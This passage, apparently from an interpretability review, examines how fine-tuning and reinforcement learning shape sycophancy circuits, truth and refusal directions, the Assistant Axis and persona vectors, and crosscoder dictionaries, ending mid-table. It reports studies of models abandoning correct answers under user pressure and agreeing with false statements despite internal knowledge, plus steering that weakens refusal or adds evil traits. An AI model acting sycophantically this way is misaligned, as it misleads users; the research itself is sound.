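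The researchers also increased caving by adding a single direction to the base model's state. They computed this direction at layer 12 by subtracting the base model's average state at the final token from the SFT model's, using prompts without hints. Caving rose from 18% to 87% on 120 other items, although 45 of these shared a question with the items used to compute the direction. A random direction of similar size had no effect. *As a Language Model* (2026) also connects the chat template to a direction that researchers can steer, though that direction affects how a model refers to itself.

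These interventions may have made the base model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, not only more likely to follow hints. The eight dialogue turns also raised accuracy without hints from 3% to 25% on the unselected questions. If the main writer selects answers in general, anything that gets a base model to answer multiple-choice questions in a chat template will also make it susceptible to hints. The difference between the SFT and base models on general prompts supports this reading. It pointed in a similar direction to the difference on multiple-choice prompts (cosine 0.70) but raised caving only to 28%. Either way, a model can start following hints in chat format without any training data that reward agreement.

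SFT appears to produce much of this effect by changing the early layers. Copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised caving from 21% to 90%. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57%. These layers come well before the readers and writers, which fits the evidence from *Weight Patching* that shallow neurons start the signal that heads in the middle layers use.

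### What reinforcement learning adds

SFT makes the circuit usable in chat format, and the final reinforcement learning stage makes hints more influential. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the reinforcement learning checkpoints trained from them, for Tülu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at three. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. They ranged from 0.009 to 0.116, so the stage typically added a few percentage points to the hint's effect. The models' confidence without the hint did not reliably fall, so lower confidence does not explain the change.

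The exception was Tülu 3 at 70 billion parameters, where susceptibility changed by −0.001 after a very small update that altered 1.8% of the stored weights.

To find out how the stage strengthens hints, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and recorded how every head distributed its attention. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention patterns in six layers, leaving its weights unchanged. The measure is

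M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own),

where S is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplied the patterns. Suppose susceptibility is 0.30 after DPO and 0.38 after reinforcement learning. If borrowing the later checkpoint's patterns raises the DPO checkpoint to 0.35, then M is 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63.

The six layers were those just below the first reader head (10 to 15 in Tülu 3 and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2). For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tülu 3, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct. The researchers also tested the swap on two kinds of hint they had held back. Three of the four cases had a difference to measure, and in those the swap moved about half of it or more.

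The first control test failed for Tülu 3. The researchers had decided in advance that the six chosen layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that excluded both those layers and the reader layers. But random sets that included layer 17, the main writer's layer, moved 63% to 74%, as much as the chosen layers did. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that excluded the chosen layers, the reader layers and the writer's layer. Every new set moved less than 30% in both directions.

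The second round shows that the swap does not work merely by disturbing the model. It left out the writer's layer, layer 17, so it does not show that the six layers are special compared with that one. In Tülu 3, swapping attention in layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping the six layers below it as well raised this to 88% or 89%. This makes sense if the middle layers direct the writer's attention, because a change in either place would alter which option the writer copies. The researchers noticed layer 17's role only after seeing the first results, and both rounds used the same 50 to 60 questions per model, so a test on new questions would be valuable.

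The swap also doesn't show which weights reinforcement learning changed, because the donor's patterns in layer 10 already reflect any changes in its first ten layers.

In another test, the researchers swapped only the queries, which a head matches against the keys of earlier positions. This moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo 2 and 46% to 50% in Tülu 3. In Tülu 3, however, swapping the keys or the values also moved a third or more each. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed the queries in both models, and the keys and values as well in Tülu 3.

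More attention from the reader heads does not explain most of the effect. Scaling their attention to match the other checkpoint's brought susceptibility no closer to that checkpoint's level in Tülu 3 and moved it 36% to 37% of the way in OLMo 2. Attention in the six middle layers also affects hint-following before any tuning. In base Llama 3.1 8B, increasing these layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal strength steadily raised susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. So reinforcement learning appears to strengthen a pathway that the base model already has.

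These results come from one institute's training recipes and may not hold for others. Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B has a susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower than the final Tülu 3 8B's on the same questions.

### Opinion heads change more than answer heads

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* offers an independent comparison and separates heads that carry a user's opinion from heads that select an answer. It uses three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one where the user states a wrong opinion, and one with no opinion but with the letters of the correct option and a wrong option swapped. A head that selects answers should matter whenever the chosen letter changes, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only when the user states one.

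In tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the study found that patching the last token's state began to undo the effect of an opinion at around layer 12, but the effect of exchanged letters only at layer 17. Patching early heads could also control the behaviour without much damage to the model's knowledge. Patching four of them reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on questions the researchers had chosen because the model switched its answers.

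The study then repeated the analysis on the base model to measure how much each kind of head had changed. Nine of the ten strongest late heads, which select answers, were the same in both models. On average, each of the ten strongest accounted for 0.118 of the total shift between answers in one model and 0.117 in the other. Plotting every late head's effect in the tuned model against its effect in the base model gave a slope of 1.01.

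For the early heads, the slope was 1.33, and seven of the ten strongest were the same in both models. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates this gap, because it favours heads that score high there by chance. The slope avoids this bias because it covers all the early heads, and it still suggests a moderate increase. Some of that increase may be due to the different prompt formats the two models received.

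The increase fits the attention-swapping result. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's tuned model share a base, and the layers where the opinion begins to affect the last token overlap with those that Gupta and colleagues swapped. In both studies, post-training strengthens the hint's influence before the model selects an answer. This is compatible with the finding that copying base weights into six heads has little effect, because the heads in the two studies may not all be the same, and a head with unchanged weights can have a larger effect if it receives a stronger signal.

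Training that reduces sycophancy can leave the heads behind it in place. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with false statements roughly one-tenth as often. The heads were still present in the newer model, and intervening on them had a larger effect than in the older one.

### Pushback without a suggested answer

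A user can also object without naming an alternative, as in "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Post-training seems to do more than strengthen an existing tendency in this case. Yao and colleagues sent this message after models had answered correctly. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did, whether its confidence in the answer had been high or low. The behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2.

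This kind of pushback also relies partly on different heads. *Tracing mechanisms* measured how much each early head contributed when a user merely expressed doubt, and found that these contributions correlated only weakly (0.27) with those when the user stated an opinion. The two cases shared four of their ten strongest heads. When the user instead objected and named another option, the correlation with the stated-opinion case was 0.73, and the two had eight of their ten strongest heads in common. Several heads specific to bare pushback strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it.

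Post-training plausibly creates heads like these, but the study compared base and tuned models only for stated opinions, so its pushback heads may already exist in the base model. At least the last step appears to reuse components the base model already had. When Gupta and colleagues patched their readers and writers, they reversed 44% of the cases in which tuned Llama gave up its answer after a challenge, and 75% of those in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the whole effect came from the writers.

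Whether base models resist pushback depends on the test. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training series. They gave each model a moral scenario with a verdict already written in the assistant's turn, then had the user disagree. In most series, models abandoned verdicts under pressure before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion initially raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points. That figure rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of a mid-training stage that introduced instruction data.

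This result may differ from Yao and colleagues' because the setups differed. Yao and colleagues' models defended answers they had chosen, mostly from four options, while Huang and Cai's models defended one of two verdicts that the researchers had written for them. Some base models have also been trained on instructions, so "before post-training" does not always mean before any instruction data.

Post-training had a clearer effect on which scenarios made a model yield. Huang and Cai used other checkpoints to predict which scenarios would make the final Tülu 3 8B yield, after accounting for how those checkpoints behaved without pressure. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model tuned differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two tuned models can therefore yield equally often but on different questions. The circuit studies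 average over questions, so they would miss much of this change.

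## Knowledge, truth, refusal and persona before and after tuning

A misleading hint can change a tuned model's answer while its internal states still favour the correct one, so a changed answer does not mean that the model's knowledge has changed. To see how tuning affects knowledge, researchers compare how base and tuned models represent facts and the truth of statements. They use similar methods to study refusal and the character a model plays.

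### Moving a direction from one model to another

Researchers find a direction by subtracting one average internal state from another. Suppose each state consisted of only two numbers, and true and false statements produced these averages:

| Model | Average state, true statements | Average state, false statements | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Tuned | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

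Tuning has moved the averages, but the two directions are nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity is (2·3 + 1·1)/(√5 · √10), or 0.99.

One way to test the base direction in the tuned model is to use it to sort that model's states into true and false statements. Each state's score is its dot product with the direction. The tuned model's average true statement scores 11 and its average false one scores 4, so the halfway cut-off is 7.5. A new statement with the state (3, 2) scores 8 and is classified as true. If the sorting works, the tuned model's states carry information about truth along the base direction.

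Steering adds the base direction to a state while the model runs, to test whether the model uses this information. Adding (2, 1) to the tuned model's average false state, (1, 2), gives (3, 3), which is much closer to its average true state. If the model then answers "TRUE", its later layers respond to the base direction. If the base direction were instead (−1, 3), at right angles to the tuned direction (3, 1), adding it would not move the state along the tuned direction.

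### Where facts affect the answer

Du and colleagues made patching maps for the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using pairs of true and false statements that differed only in their subject. Each prompt began with four solved examples so that the base models would also give the expected kind of answer.

In all the models, patching mattered at the subject, at the object (such as the country) and at the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of base Llama and its Instruct version had correlations of 0.981 to 0.998, and those of base Llama and the SFT version had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. The base and SFT maps were no less similar on the one set that came from the SFT model's own training data.

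Mistral's correlations ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, except on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation between the base and SFT models was −0.08. The SFT model tended to answer "TRUE" to false statements in this set, so almost any patch seemed to work and the map was meaningless.

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly changes where models store facts, but their maps are better evidence of where information about a fact travels. Patching a city's name in an early layer has much the same effect as changing the city in the prompt, so that position would matter even if the model stored the fact elsewhere. The maps also leave out detail, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Even so, values at some locations differed between the base and tuned Llama models by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the steps along the route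 can differ in strength even though the overall route is the same.

States patched from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, while states patched the other way often failed to change the base model's answer. Du and colleagues infer that the base model's representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning also develops new ones.

The first half of that inference is well supported. The tuned model's later layers can evidently still use facts in the form the base model gives them. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that tuned late layers work less well on states from the base model. Zhou scored tokens on which the two models' predictions differed, whereas the facts here are ones both models had already learned.

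The second half is less certain. A tuned state may carry the same fact in a new form, or it may keep the old form but include other changes that disrupt the base model's later layers. A patch replaces the whole state, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the failure does not show that the tuned model learned new facts.

### Truth

Du and colleagues found that the truth directions in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama have high cosine similarity. They then tested whether the base model's direction could replace a tuned model's own. In each test, they computed a direction from five sets of statements and applied it to a sixth, so that success could not depend on features specific to one topic.

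They measured steering by how far it moved D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

(D after steering − D before) / (1 − D before).

If steering moves D from −0.8 to 0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. An effect of 1 means the model has become certain of the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Statements about | Sorting accuracy, own direction | Sorting accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
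|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction did about as well as the tuned model's own direction, and steered slightly better on five of the six topics. Results were similar for the SFT version of Llama and the Instruct version of Mistral. The base direction works for both sorting and steering, which is stronger evidence of continuity than high cosine similarity alone.

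However, it covers only simple statements, and none of the six sets contains negations. This matters because SFT greatly improved Apertus's judgments of negated statements in Laubrock's experiments, although a classifier could already extract the answers from the base model's internal states. A truth direction can therefore survive tuning even when tuning greatly changes how the model uses that information.

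### Refusal

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct versions. To test whether the directions transferred between models, they added directions to the states for 100 harmless requests and counted the responses that opened with a refusal. This is a reasonable measure because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens.

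| Model receiving the direction | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction transfers poorly to the three fully post-trained models, but very well to the SFT model. In base Llama, the same direction produced refusals on only 59% of the harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But the two models come from separate training series, the SFT model from the Allen Institute and the Instruct model from Meta, so any difference between their recipes may explain the contrast.

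The refusal direction from the Allen Institute's SFT model also worked in Meta's Instruct model, where it produced refusals on 98% of the harmless requests. Two models tuned separately from the same base therefore respond to a refusal direction that differs from the base model's. They may have developed it because their training data were similar, or because the base model made it easy to learn.

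The low cosine similarity does not by itself show that tuning built a new refusal mechanism. Base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly track whether a request is harmful. In a tuned model, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests also reflects the upcoming refusal, so the same subtraction can measure different things in the two models. The Llama directions also come from different positions in differently formatted prompts, which could lower their similarity. However, Gemma and Qwen showed limited transfer even when the position was the same.

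Directions with different geometry can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several such refusal directions, which raised refusal rates in much the same way and differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The paper also used a sparse dictionary, which splits internal states into many separate concepts, to look for concepts active during refusal.

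"Limited transfer" is a fair summary of the results, but models differed widely. On harmful requests, adding the base direction raised Qwen's refusals from 85% to 100%, as much as adding Qwen's own direction did. In tests aimed at weakening refusal, transfer was also substantial in Qwen, but there was little in Gemma or Meta's Llama.

Refusal directions seem to transfer better from tuned models to base models. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Du and colleagues, found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that a tuned model's refusal direction also works in its base. Facts showed the opposite pattern, with base states working in tuned models but tuned states often failing in base models. A plausible explanation is that the base model's later layers can already turn a strong refusal signal into words, and tuning mainly changes what produces the signal and how the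 model represents it. Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors taken from a tuned model worked well in its base.

### Confidence

A tuned model often gives its preferred answer a different probability than its base model does. One possible source is a set of entropy neurons in the last MLP. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect which token is most likely. They write mainly along directions that the output matrix maps to roughly zero, which increases the norm of the residual stream. The final normalisation then scales down the whole stream, including the part that determines the logits. If two tokens' logits fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, the same token remains most likely, but its probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

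Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons in the last MLP with the largest output weights, then chose the ten whose effects varied least across the vocabulary. In five comparisons between base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Llama 2 families, the two models shared eight to ten of these neurons. A score that combines the neurons' weight size with the evenness of their effects changed by less than 2% on average. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence.

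Their test rules out only one version of the explanation, because it compares the neurons' output weights and not their activity. Tuning could change the neurons' activity while leaving their weights alone, as DPO did with GPT-2's toxic neurons. More activity in the same ten neurons would lower a model's confidence without changing which neurons are on the list. To settle the question, researchers would need to record the neurons' activity on the same text in both models, then swap that activity between the models and measure how much of the difference in confidence moves with it.

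### The Assistant Axis

Tuned models also present themselves as a character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates this character from the others a model can play. They used tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and had each model answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role, which gave 1,200 responses for each. Another language model judged whether each response stayed in character. For the responses that did, the researchers averaged the states over all the response tokens at a middle layer to get one vector per role. They did the same for responses in the model's normal manner. The Assistant Axis is then

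average state as the normal assistant − average of the fully played role vectors.

In all three models, the direction along which the role vectors varied most was close to the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were near the assistant's end, and roles such as bard and ghost were near the other. Steering along the axis also changed behaviour. When the researchers asked Qwen to act as an economist and steered it away from the assistant's end, its answers no longer identified it as a language model and gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

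Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction existed before tuning by taking it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base models. The base models had no chat format to follow, so they continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 continuations for each opening and steering strength, and a language model sorted these into categories.

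Steering towards the assistant's end produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive or professional speakers, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Other effects depended on the model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that tuning later adds associations such as being an AI.

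The first part of this conclusion has good support, because a direction taken from a tuned model had a coherent meaning in its base model. The evidence for the second part is indirect, because the openings encourage descriptions of human jobs and personalities, and the categories for the continuations did not include AI systems. The researchers chose the categories after summarising the continuations, so probably few speakers described themselves as AI, but openings about software or chatbots would test the claim better.

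In a second comparison, Lu and colleagues had base Gemma read the responses that tuned Gemma had written in each role, then recalculated the role vectors. The three main directions of variation had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it reads them, though this comparison doesn't show whether it would write them as well as the tuned model does.

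Each role's vector also had a cosine above 0.99 with its counterpart in the other model, but this figure is less informative. A role vector is an average state, so it includes everything the roles have in common. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, even though their second components have opposite signs. The main directions of variation do not have this problem, because the researchers subtracted the average role before computing them.

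Llama 3.1 70B fit the pattern less well. Its main direction of variation did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters, and steering the base model along that direction gave ambiguous results. The Assistant Axis still worked, so a model can have a usable assistant direction even if its characters do not vary mainly along it.

Character traits also show continuity between the base and tuned models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from checkpoints of base OLMo 3 7B. They had the model continue descriptions of a character who either had the trait or lacked it, and took the difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases. Usable directions for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions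 from the base model also steered the fully tuned model.

SFT reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness, DPO reduced it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning changed it little further. These figures measure how much steering adds to a trait, not how strongly the model shows the trait without steering, so they suggest that DPO made the model harder to steer toward evil and sycophancy. The tuned Apertus 8B model hardly responded to directions for evil taken from most of pretraining, so directions from pretraining do not carry over equally well for every trait and model.

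These results fit the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. According to the summary in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

### Shared directions, different uses

Two models can share a direction exactly and still use it differently. Suppose a hidden state has a strength of 3 along a harmfulness direction in both models. If the base model's later layers multiply this strength by 0.2 when computing the refusal logit, the direction adds 0.6 to the logit. If the tuned model's later layers multiply it by 2, the direction adds 6. The cosine between the two models' directions is 1, and a classifier using this direction would work equally well in both, but only the tuned model would be likely to refuse.

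This kind of separation occurs in real models. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models can refuse less after ordinary fine-tuning even though their states still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Negation in Apertus is another example.

Conversely, a low cosine can make two directions seem less related than they are. The earliest trait directions in OLMo 3 had a cosine of about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining, yet they could steer the tuned model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.3 is a substantial overlap. Adding a vector of length 10 along an early direction moves the state by 3 along the later one, which may be enough to change the response.

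The length of the added vector therefore matters as well as its angle. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each direction to the typical size of the states in the model they steered. Du and colleagues added their refusal directions at their original lengths, so some of the transfers may have failed because the vector was too short for the receiving model.

Successful steering shows only that a model can respond to a direction, not how much it relies on that direction in normal use. A more direct test would run the same prompt through the base and tuned models and swap only their activation strengths along the shared direction. If the tuned model's answer moved towards the base model's, the difference would lie in how strongly the earlier layers activate the direction. If the answer stayed the same, the difference would lie in how the later layers use the direction or in parts of the state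 outside it.

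## Whether tuning adds new concepts or reuses old ones

The refusal direction and the Assistant Axis both come from contrasts that researchers chose in advance, so neither can reveal a change that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can instead learn a large dictionary of directions from the models' internal states, then check which entries differ between the base and tuned models. This could in principle show whether tuning adds concepts or uses old ones differently, but the answer depends a good deal on the kind of dictionary.

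### One dictionary for one model

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + b.

Here h(x) is the residual stream at one token, each d is a direction, each f measures how active that direction is, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes each f from h(x). Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that the sum matches h(x) while nearly every f is zero. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as Python code.

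In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 entries, of which 100 are active at any token. By comparison, the states of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models they studied, have only 2,304 dimensions. Researchers usually work out what an entry represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. The two models read the same text, and the encoder combines their states into a single set of activations. Each entry has a separate vector for each model:

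h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x)·d_j,base + b_base

h_tuned(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x)·d_j,tuned + b_tuned

If a concept exists only in the tuned model, its base vector is no help in reconstructing the base model's state, so training should shrink that vector to nothing. The relative lengths of the two vectors therefore seem to show where a concept came from. The usual measure is

Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖d_j,tuned‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,tuned‖, ‖d_j,base‖)].

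Δ is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length. If the tuned vector has length 2 and the base vector 0.1, Δ is ½ · (1 + 1.9/2), or about 0.98. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call an entry chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

### How a shared concept can look new

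The original crosscoder keeps most entries inactive by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

μ · Σ f_j(x) · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖),

where μ sets the penalty's strength. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a concept that both models have look chat-only.

In complete shrinkage, training reduces a concept's base vector to zero when the concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 3 to the tuned model's state and 0.4 to the base model's. Suppose also that the entry's activation is 1 and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.5 times each vector's length. A base vector of length 0.4 would add 0.2 to the loss, all from the penalty. A base vector of length zero would add only ½ · 0.4², or 0.08, all from the error, so training removes the vector. The tuned vector shrinks to a length of 2.5. Δ is then 1, although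 the base model has the concept too.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two entries. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same vector of length 1, and its activation on some text is 2. Leaving out μ, a shared entry has a penalty of 2 · (1 + 1), or 4. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry, each with an activation of 2, have a combined penalty of 2 · 1 + 2 · 1, also 4. The reconstruction is identical too, so the loss doesn't favour the shared entry. Splitting is especially likely to be useful when the two models apply the concept to partly different texts, because each entry can then follow one model.

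In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only entries whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models often represented a concept in nearly the same way but used it in different contexts.

### Detecting false novelty and preventing it

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only entry and finds the multiple of its tuned vector that best fits the base model's states:

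β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β·f_j(x)·d_j,tuned − h_base(x)‖².

They calculate β_tuned in the same way from the tuned model's states. The ratio ν = β_base/β_tuned should be near 0 for a concept found only in the tuned model and near 1 for a shared one. Suppose an entry is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1 and a vector of length 1. If the tuned model's states contain the concept at a strength of 2 on all 100 tokens, β_tuned is 2. If the base model's states contain it at the same strength on only 50 of them, β_base is 1 and ν is 0.5.

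The method can also distinguish between the two errors. If shrinkage removed the base vector, the concept should still be present in the part of the base state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If the concept was split, other entries should already reconstruct it. Fitting the entry separately to the unreconstructed part and to the reconstruction gives two ratios. The researchers count a chat-only entry as genuine if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

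BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, largely prevents both errors. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. Because it doesn't penalize vectors for their length, a weak base vector can stay above zero. Splitting a concept uses two active entries instead of one, so training favors keeping it as a single shared entry.

The next table shows how many entries each kind of crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the later model of a pair, and how many of those labels were false according to latent scaling (ν above 0.6). The last two rows compare already tuned models with further-trained versions of the same models.

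| Later model | L1: exclusive entries | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive entries | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

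BatchTopK also finds more entries that are strongly specific to the tuned model. Among the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

However, the count of 134 chat-only entries out of 73,728 understates how much tuning added, because a BatchTopK crosscoder will miss some real but modest additions. It has limited space, and shared entries use that space more efficiently. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The crosscoder would learn it instead of a chat-only entry that reduces the tuned model's error by 1.0.

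### What remains in Gemma 2 2B

Most of the surviving entries have a recognisable meaning. One is active when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and inactive when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, requests for summaries, the length of answer the user wants, and questions that need information the model lacks, such as today's gold price.

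Several entries concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One reaches an activation of 76 when the user asks how to build a bomb and stays at zero when the user expresses dislike of French people. Another responds to the remark about French people but not to the bomb question. Minder and colleagues added each entry's vector to the tuned model's states while it read the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" The model discussed cheese in both cases, but only after declining on grounds of complexity and safety with the first entry and warning about stereotypes with the second.

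About 40% of the chat-only entries are active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. These tokens clearly matter in the tuned model, but base models handle the template badly, so an entry active on them may be chat-only even if the base model has the concept. An independent L1 crosscoder, trained on the same pair of models without the template, labelled 1.6% of its entries chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the crosscoder trained with it. The independent crosscoder was also much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

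To test whether the entries affect predictions, the researchers took the base model's state at the middle layer and added the contributions of a chosen set of entries, S:

h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ f_j(x)·d_j,tuned, summed over the entries in S.

They passed the result through the tuned model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the tuned model's normal predictions. The divergence with nothing added is the gap to be closed. Across 512 conversations, using all of the BatchTopK crosscoder's entries closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens.

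The researchers then divided the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ into two halves. Over the early tokens, the half with higher values closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%, so Δ is useful for finding important entries. But only 134 of the 1,588 entries in the higher half meet the chat-only cut-off. Much of the 50% may therefore come from concepts that both models have but the tuned model represents more strongly.

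The crosscoder's dictionary also misses a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the tuned model's state that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the base and tuned models than the part it could. Nobody knows whether the unreconstructed part contains new concepts or old ones.

### Old concepts in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs only on base models, then examined how well the same SAEs described the tuned versions. Their explanation, which they call feature drift, is that tuning keeps the existing concepts but changes when and how strongly they are active. This change in concepts parallels the reweighting that several circuit studies reported.

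The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased the variance left unexplained by the base SAEs by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the tuned one added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text. SAEs trained directly on the tuned models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter as much training data. In Qwen, transfer barely reduced the SAEs' performance, which they attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

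A base dictionary should work on the tuned model wherever the two models' states are nearly the same, so Galichin and colleagues looked separately at tokens of ordinary text where the states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's error in reconstructing the tuned state was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the tuned and base states, so the base dictionary captured a good part of what had changed. The sets of entries active in the two models had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.1 to 0.5.

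This is good evidence that the old dictionary remains useful, but weaker evidence that tuning adds no new concepts. A dictionary of 65,536 directions can approximate many unfamiliar vectors by combining entries, and the remaining error is 30% to 70% as large as the change. The low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the active entries differ between similar states of a single model. When an SAE keeps only its top 100 entries, small changes can alter which ones it keeps.

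The case study on refusal used layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers listed the base-SAE entries whose activations rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, making one list from the tuned model's states and another from the base model's. The two lists shared only five of their top 64 entries. They then combined each list's directions to match the tuned model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both combinations in the tuned model.

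| Test with 64 entries | Entries chosen in the tuned model | Entries chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
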